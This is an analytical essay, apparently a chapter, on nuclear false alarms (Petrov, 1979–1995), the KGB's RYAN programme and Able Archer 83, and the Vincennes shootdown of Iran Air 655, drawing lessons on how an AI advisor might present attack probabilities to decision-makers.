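A 9% chance of attack would be high enough to justify waking the leadership, but far too low to justify launching missiles. Whether Soviet leaders would have seen it that way is disputed. Blair (2014) holds that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. On that view, a confirmation from Petrov's bunker could have led to a launch within minutes. The BBC's article treats retaliation as almost certain.

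Podvig thinks a catastrophic outcome was extremely unlikely. By his account, Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of retaliating after absorbing an attack. An alarm from Petrov's centre went to the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff. At that point the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that could carry a launch order. They would normally have held back the order itself until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

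People in the system didn't trust it much either. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling anyone, and it sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack all the way to the top. The army command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the projected impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

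Podvig has the better case, mainly because he can explain why the Soviet Union could tolerate waiting. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A state that expects to be able to retaliate anyway gains little by firing early, so it should fire on a warning only if it is nearly certain that the attack is real. But he acknowledges that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist, and the Soviet Union was by then preparing for the option of launching while an attack was still under way. Satellite data alone would probably not have triggered a launch, but the possibility can't be ruled out.

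The answer may be different today. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that the underlying procedures have changed much, but a real move to launch on warning would make a false alarm like Petrov's far more dangerous.

### What resolved the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

Other false alarms ended in a similar way, when someone compared the warning with a source that did not share its fault.

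| Alarm | Cause | Independent check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | A training tape in a live warning computer | Raw satellite data showed no launches | Minutes |
| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | Satellites and radars showed nothing | All clear after 3 minutes, alert over after 33 |
| United States, 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Formal "no" after about 3½ minutes, alert over after 17 |
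| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | Satellites showed no launches from American missile fields | About 10 minutes |

In 1979 the check came soon enough, but only after Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had sat alone in the night without waking his wife, thinking that everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive reproduces the story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA.

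The 1980 alarms are more troubling because the alert continued even though the check was available almost immediately. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs them minute by minute. On 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, crews were starting their engines. NORAD, the command that collected all the sensor data, found no sign of an attack. The displays kept changing, however, and at one point the Pentagon's showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Everyone on the line was reportedly convinced the data were wrong, but 24 minutes into the incident the Pentagon's duty officer raised it to a more serious level, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Three days later the fault recurred and the crews ran to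 their bombers again.

A 47-cent chip caused the false alarm by inserting the digit 2 into the field for the number of incoming missiles in a message NORAD sent continuously to test its circuits. Podvig puts more of the blame on the procedures, which gave operators no way to declare that they did not trust the display. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment. An AI advisor's estimate is therefore much safer when shown next to the plain sensor readings, with an instruction about what to do when the two disagree.

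The 1995 case is the least clear. A four-stage rocket launched to study the northern lights looked like an American submarine-launched Trident missile on Russian radar. Russia's leaders reportedly tracked it for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues argue that Russia's satellites probably reassured them by showing no launches from American missile fields. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts that he did, citing some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin only after the event.

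In this case satellites corrected a radar, but the 1983 error came from a satellite. From 1984 the Soviet Union kept an additional satellite over the Atlantic almost continuously, so that two satellites would watch the missile fields from very different angles and sunlight could not trigger false alarms in both at once.

### Detecting a launch and inferring an attack

Unlike in 1983, when there was no launch, the radar in 1995 correctly tracked a real but harmless rocket. A second radar would only have confirmed that the rocket was there. Norway had announced the flight in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators.

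The probability of an attack is the probability of a launch multiplied by the probability that the launch is an attack. With illustrative numbers, an advisor in 1983 might have estimated a 0.01% chance of a launch and a nearly 100% chance that any launch was an attack. In 1995 it might have estimated a nearly 100% chance of a launch and a 0.01% chance that it was an attack. Both give an overall chance of about 1 in 10,000, but the useful next step was to consult another sensor in 1983 and to telephone Norway in 1995. A leader who received only the combined figure would not know which to do.

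Even a real enemy missile would leave some doubt about intent, because the launch might be an accident. Podvig reports that, for this reason, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single launch, or even a single nuclear explosion. Strategic warning is almost entirely a matter of judging uncertain intent, as it was for Israel in October 1973.

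## The KGB's RYAN programme and Able Archer 83

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. He made the search for signs of such a strike the service's top priority. The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". Officers abroad collected warning signs, while a computer model in Moscow scored Soviet strength against American strength. The programme was an early attempt to use a computer to help estimate an adversary's intent.

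*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), gives details of the model. The study stayed secret until 2015.

Some of the Soviet leaders' reasons for fear were better than others. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, writes in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the programme. NATO was also about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning time for a strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes. They put the missile's range at 2,500 km, but it was actually 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

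### What officers had to watch for

The KGB assumed that NATO would need seven to ten days between a preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself, and it wanted its officers to watch for preparations during that time. According to PFIAB, officers in the United States had to track the president's airborne headquarters, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Those in London had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

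The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), describes a fuller list from East German files. It included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

The idea made some sense, since a government planning a nuclear war might well do some of these things. But they all have ordinary causes too, and an officer who had never counted the cars on normal evenings could not know whether a full car park was unusual.

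### A score of 45 out of 100

The KGB developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning committee supplied secret data on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

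The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. PFIAB gives these levels:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model had calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

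The declassified text also includes a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack pre-emptively within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. But PFIAB found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores, and could not tell how much the scores influenced its thinking.

A score of 45 measured capability, not the probability of an attack. The KGB inferred intent from it by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack once it was far enough ahead. To test that assumption, the KGB would have needed to know how often states with such a lead attack. The most obvious precedent was reassuring, because the United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them on the Soviet Union.

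The score could also fall without any change in American intentions. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stood still, the score would have dropped from 45 to 40. The score had no time window, so leaders could not use it to judge whether to worry about this week or the next decade. No outcome could show that 45 should have been 52, so experience could not correct the score.

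The score may have been a reasonable measure of strength. American simulations resembling the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required. That was a good reason to protect missiles and submarines better. PFIAB suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A leader watching the score approach 40 could easily have mistaken it for a measure of how close an attack was.

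### How the question shaped the reports

None of the KGB political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow kept asking for them.

The clearest examples in PFIAB's account date from early 1984. The London station sent Moscow a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base, which it had learned about from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow praised that report as especially interesting. KGB field reports did not usually name their sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell whether the information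 came from a spy or from the press.

PFIAB describes a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which increased their fear. American agencies may have added to that fear. The FBI noted that some double agents had given the Soviets material that could suggest the United States was preparing a pre-emptive attack.

A hypothetical example shows how far such a cycle can move an estimate. Suppose an officer with orders to look for blood drives finds one in 90% of ordinary months and in 95% of months before a war. The report is then only about 1.06 times as likely before a war, so it is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose also that an analyst in Moscow treats each such report as 1.5 times as likely before a war, and counts 20 of them as independent. Even though nobody has seen the United States prepare for an attack, the analyst's estimated odds of one rise more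 than 3,000-fold, which turns a chance of 1 in 100,000 into about 3%.

The KGB adopted one sensible safeguard in February 1983, when it began requiring stations to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. These reports could have brought the estimate down, but the London station often failed to send them, and Moscow was more inclined to praise officers who found something. An AI advisor asked to list signs of an attack could go wrong in the same way, by returning every apparent sign without checking how common it is.

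### Able Archer and the Soviet alert

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, uses an American after-action report to correct an account that gave the start date as 2 November.

In the Able Archer 83 script, a war that began in Yemen drew in the superpowers, and Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway fell to the Soviet Union (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). Soviet forces then entered West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with its own chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on East European cities, and finally with an all-out attack.

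That year's exercise had some new features. NATO tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Its messages moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through several stages to a general alert, whereas in earlier years the forces had been on general alert throughout. Some American aircrews also practised taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

PFIAB calls the scale of the Soviet response unparalleled for this exercise. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions. From 4 to 10 November it suspended nearly all other military flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them, and some aircraft went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. According to the National Security Archive, intercepted signals showed that the alert of the Soviet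 4th Air Army, in Poland, "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". On 8 or 9 November, Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a heightened alert at American bases.

### Perroots's decision not to respond

American intelligence noticed only part of this at the time. The suspension of flights overlapped with a Soviet holiday, so it did not look strange at first. The extent of the alert became clear only two weeks after the exercise ended.

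Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for US air forces in Europe, told his commander what the Soviet forces were doing. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), American officers would ordinarily have responded with similar steps, if only to show that they were watching. Perroots instead recommended leaving American readiness unchanged. Six weeks earlier, Petrov had also added his own judgement to an alarm.

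PFIAB calls Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", since nobody had told him that Moscow might be afraid of an attack. He came to see it as a narrow escape. In January 1989, as he was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he asked what might have happened if American forces had begun a precautionary build-up. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) reports that the CIA, in its response, admitted intelligence failures and the possibility of "serious escalatory consequences".

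Perroots's question concerns how much an American alert would have changed the probability of attack, which a single estimate of that probability leaves out. Suppose that a nuclear attack would do 1,000 units of harm, that going on alert first would reduce this to 900, and that the alert itself would do 1 unit of harm. If the chance of attack is 2% either way, the expected harm is 20 without the alert and 19 with it, so the alert is worthwhile. If the alert frightens the other side and raises the chance to 3%, the expected harm becomes 28. Even a rise to just over 2.1% would cancel the benefit. A commander therefore needs two estimates of the chance of attack, one that assumes an alert and one that assumes none.

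### The American estimates of 1984

Until May 1984, American intelligence agencies had produced no national estimate of whether the Soviet Union had feared a first strike. The analysts then wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and they repeated this almost word for word in August. They dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda against the new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet response to Able Archer as a counter-exercise.

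This explanation was reasonable, since Moscow was campaigning against those missiles, but the analysts were too confident in it. They admitted that they had inadequate information about what Soviet leaders were thinking, and that they had not examined in detail how Moscow assessed NATO's exercises. They argued that frightened Soviet leaders would have raised the readiness of all their forces. But as PFIAB points out, American intelligence had not seen a Soviet alert of that kind since the Second World War, so its absence was weak evidence. After Able Archer, analysts had apparently also assumed that units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness. Israel's leaders had made much the same mistake about their silent listening devices in 1973.

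In June 1984 William Casey, the head of the CIA, sent President Reagan a different view, from his warning staff. The Soviet Union had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, switched tractor plants to making tanks and delayed troop rotations. Casey argued that such steps were too costly to be bluster. This was a good argument that Moscow was serious, but a state planning to attack might have taken the same steps as one that feared an attack. Reagan called the list "really scary". Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, was less convinced, partly because he knew, as Soviet leaders did not, that the idea of an American first strike was preposterous.

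By 1988 the intelligence agencies accepted that the RYAN programme had come from genuine concern among Soviet leaders. They put this finding in an annex that very few people could read, while a more widely circulated estimate that December repeated earlier doubts about this. Restricting the finding to the annex was also a form of withholding.

PFIAB thought the analysts had been wrong, but it objected more to their offering a single strong conclusion. It wanted them to set out three possible explanations: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear. For each, they would give rough odds, such as "two to one", and assess the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. A reader who thought real fear was the least likely explanation could then still avoid provocative exercises, because ignoring it would be so dangerous if it were true.

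This is close to the reasoning behind an action threshold, but PFIAB applied it mainly to the danger of war. Wrongly believing that the Soviets were afraid would also have done harm. Some American officials suspected that Britain was using the scare to delay the missiles, and if the fear was only propaganda, a delay would have rewarded the propaganda. That would have been a reason not to delay the missiles, but hardly a reason not to tone down an exercise.

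The estimates may also have influenced Reagan less than PFIAB implies. The National Security Archive quotes his diary for 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, where he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. He later asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were just making propaganda, so he evidently did not consider the matter settled.

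### How real was the danger?

PFIAB had "little doubt" that Able Archer worried the Soviet side, though it found the depth of the worry hard to gauge. Its best evidence is that Moscow ordered many of its precautions in secret, which a government that only wanted to impress Western voters would have had little reason to do. PFIAB also relied on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain and described the fear inside the service. Nate Jones, a researcher at the National Security Archive, goes further and argues that the Soviet Union actively prepared for a surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports that the State Department removed 15 pages about the exercise from its official history. The Archive republished them with other records, which it says show that Soviet military leaders feared a pre-emptive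 strike.

Miles thinks the near miss is a myth, and much of his evidence comes from the archives of the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that the step to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down in September, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic matters. Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the programme were still to come, and the KGB did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986.

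Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. East German calm does not prove that the Soviet General Staff was calm, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Miles dates the end of the alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, and argues that frightened commanders would probably not have relaxed then. According to PFIAB, flights were suspended until the 10th and the alert was over by the 11th. If those dates are right, the argument is much weaker. Miles also quotes Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who insisted in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but PFIAB reports that Akhromeyev was quoted in 1984 as saying that war was imminent.

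Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders never came close to ordering a strike, since no known document shows them even discussing one. That is compatible with PFIAB's finding, probably also correct, that parts of the Soviet military took the possibility of an attack seriously enough to prepare for it. PFIAB's wording is more cautious than popular accounts of a world close to nuclear war. In War on the Rocks, Miles complains that such accounts seize on one passage in Perroots's memorandum. The memorandum is good evidence about the Soviet alert and Perroots's later worries, but much weaker evidence of what Moscow would have done if the Americans had responded.

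### What different reporting would have changed

The KGB officers in London passed on trivial items, such as the newspaper story and the blood drive, but left out where the information came from, how ordinary it was and what they thought of it. They would have done far less harm by adding "from a British newspaper, and we do not believe it means war." Withholding the trivial items would also have calmed Moscow, but it would have meant trusting the same officers to recognise the one item that mattered. Rupp's reports from NATO were more useful because he was in a position to see real preparations for war and reported that there were none.

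The KGB could still have reported the strength score, but it should have labelled the score as a measure of power and separately estimated whether the United States had decided to attack.

On the American side, a warning that the Soviets might be afraid would probably not have changed Perroots's advice, but it would have made the outcome depend less on one officer's instinct. A different officer, told only that Soviet units were preparing nuclear weapons, might have followed the usual practice and raised the US alert level to match. A warning of even a 10% chance that Moscow feared the exercise was real would have given that officer a reason to hesitate.

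It would also have justified easy precautions beforehand. Miles writes that the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out of Able Archer to signal that it was only a rehearsal, and cites a 1989 interview with McFarlane. Yet McFarlane told PFIAB he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise while in office. PFIAB also found that the president's daily intelligence briefings for the period never mentioned it.

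## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers and his crew mistakenly thought they were firing at an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, whereas Petrov's computer had shown him missiles that did not exist.

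Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added a review, called an endorsement. Fogarty served on Crist's staff, and he had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage. The tapes are still good evidence, because they record the flight second by second and show which buttons most operators pressed, though not those pressed by Rogers and his closest advisers.

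### A gunfight on the surface

American warships had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark that May, commanders told captains they did not have to be shot at before responding. In April 1988 Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with the US Navy. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

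On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and a frigate closed in and opened fire at 10:13 local time, and the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 10:17, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The flight was 27 minutes late, and the control tower had not told the pilot about the fighting.

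At 10:20 one of the cruiser's guns jammed with a round in the barrel. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked contacts and controlled the weapons.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The ship's radar, computers and missiles formed a single combat system called Aegis. The table shows the data Aegis recorded alongside the crew's actions and reports, with distances in nautical miles.

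| Local time | Aegis record | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft over the Bandar Abbas runway at 900 feet, civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, civilian code only | A supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | An officer tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching |
| 10:22 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
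| 10:23 | 15 miles away at about 11,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet and 385 knots as the missiles leave | The ship later reports an aircraft at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, descending |

The aircraft's first label, "unknown assumed enemy", came from a standing order to treat every track originating in Iran that way. The label reflected only where the aircraft had come from. Crist later ordered a correction to that rule.

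The identification supervisor mistakenly attributed a military code to the airliner. Transponders answer radio interrogations with codes, and any aircraft can use Mode III codes, while Mode II codes are military. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, but the supervisor saw on a separate indicator the Mode II code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. That indicator accepted replies only from a chosen distance, and an operator had to adjust the setting by hand as the aircraft moved. Fogarty found that the supervisor had left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

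The supervisor reported a "possible" F-14. Within about a minute, one colleague reported an F-14 to other ships without the word "possible", and another typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen. The main computer never recorded a military code for the aircraft. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the captain's team, queried the aircraft's transponder again and got only a civilian code. One officer saw that the aircraft was climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly commercial. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. Nobody else challenged the F-14 identification.

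The large screens in front of Rogers showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Operators read the altitude as a number on their own consoles and had to remember an earlier number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The reports reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the coordinator began announcing a falling altitude whenever there was a gap on the internal voice circuit, eventually shouting. Rogers's adviser on air threats could have checked the console in front of him but did not. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report.

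The error then reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft had been diving and outside its normal air corridor. In fact, it was climbing and inside the corridor, a little over 3 miles from the centreline of an airway 20 miles wide.

### Unanswered warnings

American ships broadcast five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. According to the US Navy's briefing, commercial aircraft would not answer on the military channel. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the international channel either, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. Even if he was listening, he might not have realised that calls to an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" were meant for him. The last warning on the international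 channel, from another ship, USS Sides, included the aircraft's civilian code, but it came less than a minute before Rogers fired.

An attacker would have ignored the warnings, but an airliner probably would have too, so the aircraft's silence was weak evidence of hostile intent. The crew's experience may have made it seem stronger. Of the 150 challenges that American ships in the area had issued over the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked threatening. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control area alone in one week that July.

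### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for a regular Iran Air service. They said they had told the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it. A third crew member recalled people yelling about a commercial aircraft. Fogarty's timeline includes no message passing this identification to the Vincennes.

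The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He gave four reasons: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, he had detected no radar signals from it, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. His judgement shows that a calmer reading was possible, but he had an easier decision than Rogers because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

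### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts or rejects information that does not fit it. In their account, the supposed military code convinced the coordinator, so he expected an attacking aircraft and perceived a descent.

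The explanation is plausible, but the two specialists arrived after the hearings had ended. The ship did not record the voice circuit the coordinator used, so his words are known only from testimony. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles had hit it.

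Another possible source is a reused track number. The airliner briefly had the number 4474 before it became 4131. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes looked at that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 in the Vincennes's report. Fogarty found that the two aircraft never had the same number at the same time, but an operator could still have looked up the airliner's old number.

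The tapes give firmer evidence of stress. One operator pressed the button requesting radar authorisation more than 20 times before the captain turned the firing key, while the officer who had to approve the request kept pressing the wrong buttons. Crist called that officer inexperienced.

### The captain's defence

Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he considered the gunboats the more immediate danger. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. By his account, it kept coming straight towards him from an airfield that had launched fighters in April, it ignored warnings, and his crew told him it was descending and speeding up. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, and his own defences became less effective within 10 miles.

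Fogarty and Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Department of Defense withdrew the one administrative censure that Crist had reported.

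Crowe's defence is strong against blame, since Rogers could act only on what he was told. But it requires only that nobody had ruled out an attack, and Rogers had to be fairly sure of one for firing to be the better bet. Suppose that firing on a real attacker would save 50 lives on average, allowing for the chance that the attack would fail anyway, and that firing on an airliner would kill 290. The action threshold is then 290 ÷ 340, or about 85%. Even if firing on an attacker would save 290 lives, the threshold would still be 50%.

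Ruling out a suicide attack would have been nearly impossible. The force's written guidance warned that such an attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. If so, a steady climb inside an air corridor could not show that an aircraft was harmless. The probability of an attack would then depend almost entirely on the base rate, which must have been very low because more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

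Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. This disagreement matters for designing an advisor because better altitude data would have helped only if Rogers had been willing to treat a climb as reassuring.

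### The TADMUS experiments

Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The navy also began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that the programme responded to two opposite errors. The Stark's captain had wrongly judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held his fire, and Rogers had fired on a harmless airliner. The paper notes that altitudes between 10,000 and 20,000 feet are particularly hard to interpret, because both threatening and harmless aircraft fly there. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes in that range, where knowing whether it was climbing or descending was more useful than any single altitude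 reading.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996) that experienced officers using existing displays in a simulator made some of the same mistakes as the Vincennes crew. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat when new information contradicted it. This makes scenario fulfillment a more believable explanation, because capable people made such errors even outside combat.

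The researchers then designed new displays. One plotted an aircraft's altitude and distance over time. Another listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, with the assumptions behind it. A revised version also had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

They tested an earlier version on eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Each team ran two scenarios with the new displays and two without, all crowded with ambiguous contacts. With the new displays, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, though not at the last one. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and spent less time exchanging routine data by voice. The number of aircraft they warned did not change.

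These results are more relevant to the Stark's error than to the Vincennes's. Defending a ship faster against real threats does not prevent a crew from firing on an airliner, and the published results do not include how often teams fired on neutral aircraft. Participants rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but that was only their opinion. The experiment also could not separate the effects of the individual displays. Officers looked most often at the quick summaries and found the evidence panel most useful when they had time to read it.

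The programme's last experiment was meant to test the new displays and training together. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe a plan to compare eight six-person teams using standard displays with eight that received the new displays and about five and a half hours of training. The trainees would practise Gulf scenarios, replay the difficult moments and criticise their own teamwork. Only four teams had finished by June 1999, so they had no results for the combination, but they say earlier experiments had shown benefits from the displays and the training separately.

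### Would a better presentation have helped?

Aegis gave no estimate of intent, and Crowe pointed out that it had never been advertised as able to identify aircraft types. It supplied data and left the interpretation to the crew, as an AI advisor would if it reported only evidence. On the Vincennes, this allowed the crew's mistaken interpretation to stand even though the system's data were correct.

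An explicit probability might have helped, depending on its inputs. Suppose that an advisor started with even odds between an attacker and an airliner, because of the gunfight. Suppose also that a steady climb was five times as likely from an airliner, and that radio silence was 1.2 times as likely from an attacker. The odds of an attack would be

1 × 1/5 × 1.2 = 0.24,

or a probability of about 19%. If the advisor had used the crew's reports instead, it might have treated a descent as five times as likely from an attacker and the military code as 20 times as likely. The odds would then be

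1 × 5 × 1.2 × 20 = 120,

or about 99%. An advisor that took the typed "F-14" tag as a fact would have turned the crew's mistake into a precise number and returned it to them with a computer's authority. Even with the correct data, starting odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an attack would have given 49%, close to the lower of the two action thresholds. A captain in a gunfight might well have started there.

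Rogers heard that the aircraft might be commercial, so mentioning a rival hypothesis was not enough. A line on the large screen reading "possible airliner: climbing since take-off, military code unconfirmed" would have stayed in view after the officer sat down, and shown Rogers what to check. A full list of evidence would probably have gone unread. An alert that appeared only when a spoken report contradicted the radar would have required less attention, but it would have had to work within 20 to 30 seconds. Fogarty and Crowe recommended simpler changes. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and an indicator setting that followed the aircraft automatically, and Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending".

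Removing the "F-14" tag alone might have changed little. Crowe argued that the crew would have treated an "assumed hostile" aircraft in much the same way, which is a good reason to examine that label more closely. "Unidentified, departed Bandar Abbas" would have given Rogers the same information without the assumption of hostility. He might still have fired, given the gunfight and the intelligence warnings. A neutral label would also have made a captain somewhat more likely to repeat the Stark's mistake of waiting too long.

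## How officials read and misuse probability estimates

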